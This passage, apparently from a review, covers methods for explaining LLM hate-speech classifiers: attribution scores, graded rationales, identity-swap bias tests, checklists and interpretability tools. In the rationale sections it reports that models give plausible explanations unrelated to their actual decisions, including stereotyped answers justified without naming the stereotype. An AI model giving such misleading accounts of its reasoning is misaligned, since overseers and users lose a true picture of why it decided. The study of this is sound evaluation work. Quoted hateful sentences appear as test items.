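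The model's earlier words help predict its next one, but the question may have led the model to write those earlier words. Someone who sees 29% of the attribution on the model's own words might therefore conclude that the question mattered less than it did. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

The same mistake is easy to make in moderation, although the experiment did not involve hate speech. Suppose a model reads the invented post about Muslim neighbours and writes "This compares Muslims to rats" before it gives the label. The probabilities below are also invented.

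| Text the model receives before the label | Probability of "hate" |
|---|---|
| Full post and original reason | 0.95 |
| Post without "rats", original reason | 0.90 |
| Post without "rats", new reason | 0.30 |

The word "rats" scores 0.05 if the original reason stays in place, because that reason still mentions rats, and 0.65 if the model writes a new one. A moderator who wants to know whether the model would have flagged the post without that word needs the 0.65 score. The 0.05 score shows only that the post has little further effect once the reason exists. A model's wording is often partly random, so averaging the score over several new reasons is better.

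The ranking of prompt tokens by influence also depends on whether their effect is measured on the logit or on the log-probability. For the same answers, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57.

Integrated Gradients can also lose its main guarantee, that the scores add up to the change in the output. This happened with OLMoE, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. The sum of the scores differed from the change in the output by 47% to 121% of that change, depending on the number of steps. Keeping the selection of parts fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps. The scores were still informative, since removing tokens in the order of their scores had more effect than removing them in random order for 91% of the answer tokens.

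Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities that these methods need. A developer could prompt the model to output a confidence score, but this is a poor substitute for some models. When Wenchang Wang and Song did so, MiniMax M3.1 Flash output a score of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong labels.

### Word scores on hateful posts

There is little evidence on how well word scores work for large language models that classify hate speech. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, fine-tuned three models with three to seven billion parameters on HateXplain and tested a new scoring method. It records the network's internal state h after each token, subtracts the state produced by the prompt without a post, and looks for a simple rule A that approximates how the state changes:

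hₜ₊₁ ≈ A hₜ

The method breaks this rule down into patterns and keeps the five strongest. A token scores high if the change in state at that token lies along those patterns.

The table compares the method with Integrated Gradients and with PCA, which finds the directions in which the internal states vary most. Recall is the share of reference words that a method put in its top ten. The last column shows how far accuracy on hateful posts fell when the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens.

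| Model | Scoring method | Recall | Fall in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | DMDIntel | 0.64 | 45.5 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 50.7 |
| | PCA | 0.60 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | DMDIntel | 0.64 | 44.3 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 57.0 |
| | PCA | 0.60 | 47.8 |
| Mistral 7B | DMDIntel | 0.65 | 44.5 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| | PCA | 0.67 | 51.2 |

The reference words came from GPT-4.1, which ranked the words in each post by their importance to the label, so recall measures plausibility. The masking test is better evidence of faithfulness, and DMDIntel came last in that test for Llama and Qwen. Joshi and colleagues say that it always came first or second, but their results contradict this. They also didn't mask random words for comparison.

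The scores depend on the model's internal states, not on a particular label, so they can't show whether a word pushed the model towards "hateful" or away from it. The models had also been fine-tuned to answer in one or two tokens, so the results may not apply to a general-purpose model that follows a written policy or reasons before it answers. Yifan Wang et al.'s comparison of 16 scoring methods included prompted models, but none had more than eight billion parameters.

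### Reasons the model writes

A model rationale can state a relation between words that scores for individual words can't express, such as that a post compares a group to animals. It can also help explain a mistake. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck texts that quote hate speech to challenge it. In its rationales, it acknowledged the quotation but still objected to the quoted words, which suggests that it was applying a strict rule rather than missing the quotation. Highlighting the quoted words would not have shown which of these had happened.

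However, a model can write a sensible reason that has little to do with its answer. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave stereotyped answers and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Lanham and colleagues found that the degree to which a model's answer depended on the reasoning it wrote beforehand varied with the task and was often lower in larger models.

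### The same sentence about another group

The identity swaps by Wenchang Wang and Song also show how a model's stated reasons can change with the group named in a sentence. Each of their four models returned a brief reason with its label, so the researchers could compare the reasons for sentences that differed only in the group.

In those swaps, Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. GLM-5.3-Flash missed them 1.6 points more often, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.1. MiniMax did not clearly miss them more often.

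The researchers then looked at templates where a model missed the statement about women but correctly labelled the same statement about other groups. A program searched the model's reasons for two kinds of phrase: those that mention a protected group or characteristic, and those that deny the statement targets a group or treat it as a personal feeling or an attack on an individual. A template counted as a contrast if the reason for the missed statement contained the second kind and at least one reason for a correctly labelled version contained the first.

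| Model and group missed | Templates | Denial or personal reading when missed | Same, for other groups | Contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 30 | 73% | 4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek, women | 16 | 56% | 7% | 9 |
| GLM, women | 6 | 67% | 6% | 4 |
| MiniMax, women | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 15 | 60% | 5% | 9 |

For example, the reason Hy4 gave for "I really can't stand women like you" was "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence named trans people instead, Hy4 called it an expression of strong aversion to transgender people as a group. Hy4's 22 contrasts include reasons like "personal dislike" and claims that the target was an individual or that the statement did not attack a protected group.

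The search may slightly exaggerate the contrast, because its list of personal phrases includes "toward a woman" but apparently no equivalent for the other groups. Ordinary usage could also account for some of the difference, since people often say "that woman" just to identify someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. This might explain why GLM treated "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against an individual, but not why Hy4 labelled "Women are just so sickening" harmless.

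Wenchang Wang and Song treat these reasons as the criteria a model states, not as an account of how it reached the label. They cite earlier evidence that written explanations often differ from a model's internal process. Their prompt also lists the label before the reason. If a model wrote its answer in that order, the reason came too late to influence the label, although the model may have reasoned before it answered.

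Another result suggests that the models don't consistently apply the criteria in their explanations. All four labelled "She should be killed" hateful, although HateCheck counts it as not hateful because it concerns an individual and names no group. GLM's reason for the "that woman" sentence implies that it excludes threats against individuals, in which case it should have excluded this one too.

The criteria a model states still matter because moderators and users may see them. A platform would struggle to defend labeling a sentence personal dislike when it is about women but hate speech when it is about trans people, regardless of how the model chose the labels.

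The reasons about immigrants have better support. Hy4's excess misses on these statements rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points once the prompt included HateCheck's definition. For 13 statements that it had previously caught, its explanation was that the definition does not list immigrants. The labels changed when an experiment changed the supposed cause, so this reason probably does describe what affected them.

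The definition lists sex, but the excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 still gave a denial or a personal reading for 20 of the 27 statements about women that it missed. All four models come from Chinese companies and the sentences are short English templates, so results may differ for other models and real posts.

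### Grading a written reason

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, combine a written reason with a form of occlusion. They give each reason four scores between 0 and 1 and average them:

- **Conclusion:** 1 if the reason states whether the post is hateful.
- **Quotation:** how far the probability of "hateful" changes when a program masks the words that the reason quotes. For a harmless label, the score is 1 minus the change. Quoting nothing, or the whole post, scores 0.
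- **Target:** 1 if the reason names a group from a list of protected groups, which a platform can replace with its own.
- **Consistency:** for a hateful label, 1 if the quotation score is at least 0.3 and the target score is 1.

Suppose a reason for the post about Muslim neighbours includes the label "hateful", a mention of Muslims and the quoted word "rats", and masking "rats" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, a drop of 0.5. The overall score is then (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875.

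The quotation score is the main addition, because it checks whether the words quoted in a model's reason affected its label. On HateXplain, Mistral 7B was slightly more accurate than LLaMA 8B (0.670 compared with 0.635), but its quotation score was much lower (0.195 compared with 0.640). Mistral's reasons often quoted words that made little difference to its labels, which its accuracy doesn't show. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.677. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards.

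A high quotation score shows that the quoted words matter, but not that they matter for the stated reason. In one of Hu and Lee's examples, a post labelled non-hateful in the dataset uses "white trash" in an insult that seems to be aimed at the Ku Klux Klan. A stated reason that the post was hateful towards white people received a perfect score of 1, although this was arguably a misreading.

The published formulas also prevent any reason for a harmless label from scoring above 0.75 overall. A harmless label scores 1 for consistency only if the reason names no protected group and has a quotation score below 0.3, but naming a group and having a high quotation score both raise the overall score.

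Hu and Lee also asked three experts about posts where GPT-4o and the dataset disagreed. The experts sided with the model 74.8% of the time when the overall score was above 0.5, and with the dataset 77.3% of the time when it was 0.5 or lower. Hu and Lee suggest using high scores to find doubtful labels. But the experts had seen the model's prediction and explanation, so a well-written explanation may have persuaded them even when the original label was right.

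### Ten questions instead of one

Girón and colleagues developed a checklist of ten narrow questions for a model to answer about a post, instead of asking it directly whether the post is hateful. The questions include whether the post contains a slur, dehumanises its target, threatens harm, or quotes a hostile message without endorsing it. The model answers each question separately, giving a short justification and then "yes" or "no". A decision tree trained on labelled posts then turns the ten answers into a label.

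Anyone can follow the tree's steps. Mistral 24B answered that a post saying "women ain't shit" contains a slur, that the writer endorses it, that it makes no threat, that it is dehumanising and that it does not blame women for society's problems. About 60% of the training posts with the same answers were hateful, so the tree labelled the post hateful. Word scores can't show a rule in which a slur counts differently depending on whether the writer endorses the message.

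The checklist usually classified posts better than a direct question did. On HateXplain, it raised the AUC of Gemma 3 12B from 0.662 to 0.831. Part of the improvement may come from the labelled posts used to train the tree, since the direct question used none. Those posts came from other datasets, however. The ten questions also take more computation than a direct question. With Gemma 3 27B, they took 2.7 seconds per post on a single graphics processor.

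The tree shows exactly how the model's answers led to the label, but those answers may be wrong. "Ain't shit", for example, is a general insult, not a slur against women. Girón and colleagues called the "not hateful" label on the post in African American English an error. That post took the same path through the tree, because the model read "dirty" as dehumanising. The path shows a developer which answer to question, but the justification for that answer is another model rationale that may be unfaithful.

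The trees also made little use of the question of whether a post targets a protected group. Girón and colleagues suggest that answers about dehumanisation and threats usually make it redundant. None of their five published example paths includes it. A notice based on such a path could therefore leave out the one condition that every definition of hate speech shares. A developer could add some of the missing detail by calculating word scores separately for each question, for example to check that "rats" produced the "yes" for dehumanisation.

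### Features and attention heads

Neither word scores nor written reasons show how a model calculates its label. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three questions: whether a network encodes a property, whether one of its parts causes a behaviour, and what procedure leads from the input to the output.

Sparse autoencoders, which the tool for inspecting a BERT news classifier used, help with finding properties. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

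z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the language model, z is a much longer list of features, and ĥ is an approximation of h computed from z. Training adjusts the matrices W and the lists b to make ĥ close to h with only a few active features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature.

A feature that responded to "rats", "vermin" and "infestation" when they describe people would show a connection between these words that separate word scores miss. But any name given to the feature would be a guess based on examples, and the model might not use the feature to choose its label. To test whether it does, a developer would have to change the feature's activity and see whether the label changed.

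Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as altering an input and then restoring the original activity in selected parts of the network. For example, a developer could run a model on "I hate women", save the activity of one part, and copy it into a run on "I hate Mondays". If the probability of "hateful" rises, that part carries information that can affect the label. Working out the whole procedure the model uses is much harder. Researchers have done so for tasks far simpler than applying a hate speech policy, such as finding the indirect object of a sentence.

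Some researchers look for bias in attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms in each layer. Alam examined a method in which researchers ask a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They count an answer as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it does not choose, and look for heads with high scores in the unfair answers but not in the fair ones. Alam had already ruled out response length as the main explanation for the scores, and found that the wording of the prompt explained much more, 64% of their variation.

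For any one prompt, a head with a high score might have been responding to bias or merely to the name of a group. When Alam asked for short answers, nearly all the unfair ones named a group and nearly all the fair ones did not. Alam calls the result non-identifiable because no further analysis of the same answers could separate the two explanations.

Switching off the selected heads did not make the models fairer. In three of four tests, the share of unfair answers rose by 1.3 to 11.1 percentage points. In the fourth it fell by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers could no longer be classified, so the fall reflects damage to the model rather than less bias. Switching off heads chosen for their high scores in fair answers made the models less likely to decline to answer, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect.

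Alam tested two models with seven and eight billion parameters on stereotype questions, so the result may not hold for larger models or for hate speech. The same difficulty could easily arise with hate speech, because hateful posts name groups more often than other posts. An attention head that is more active on hateful posts may be responding only to words like "Muslims". To find out, a developer would need to test the head on harmless posts that name groups and hateful posts that don't, then switch it off and check both the labels and the quality of the model's answers.
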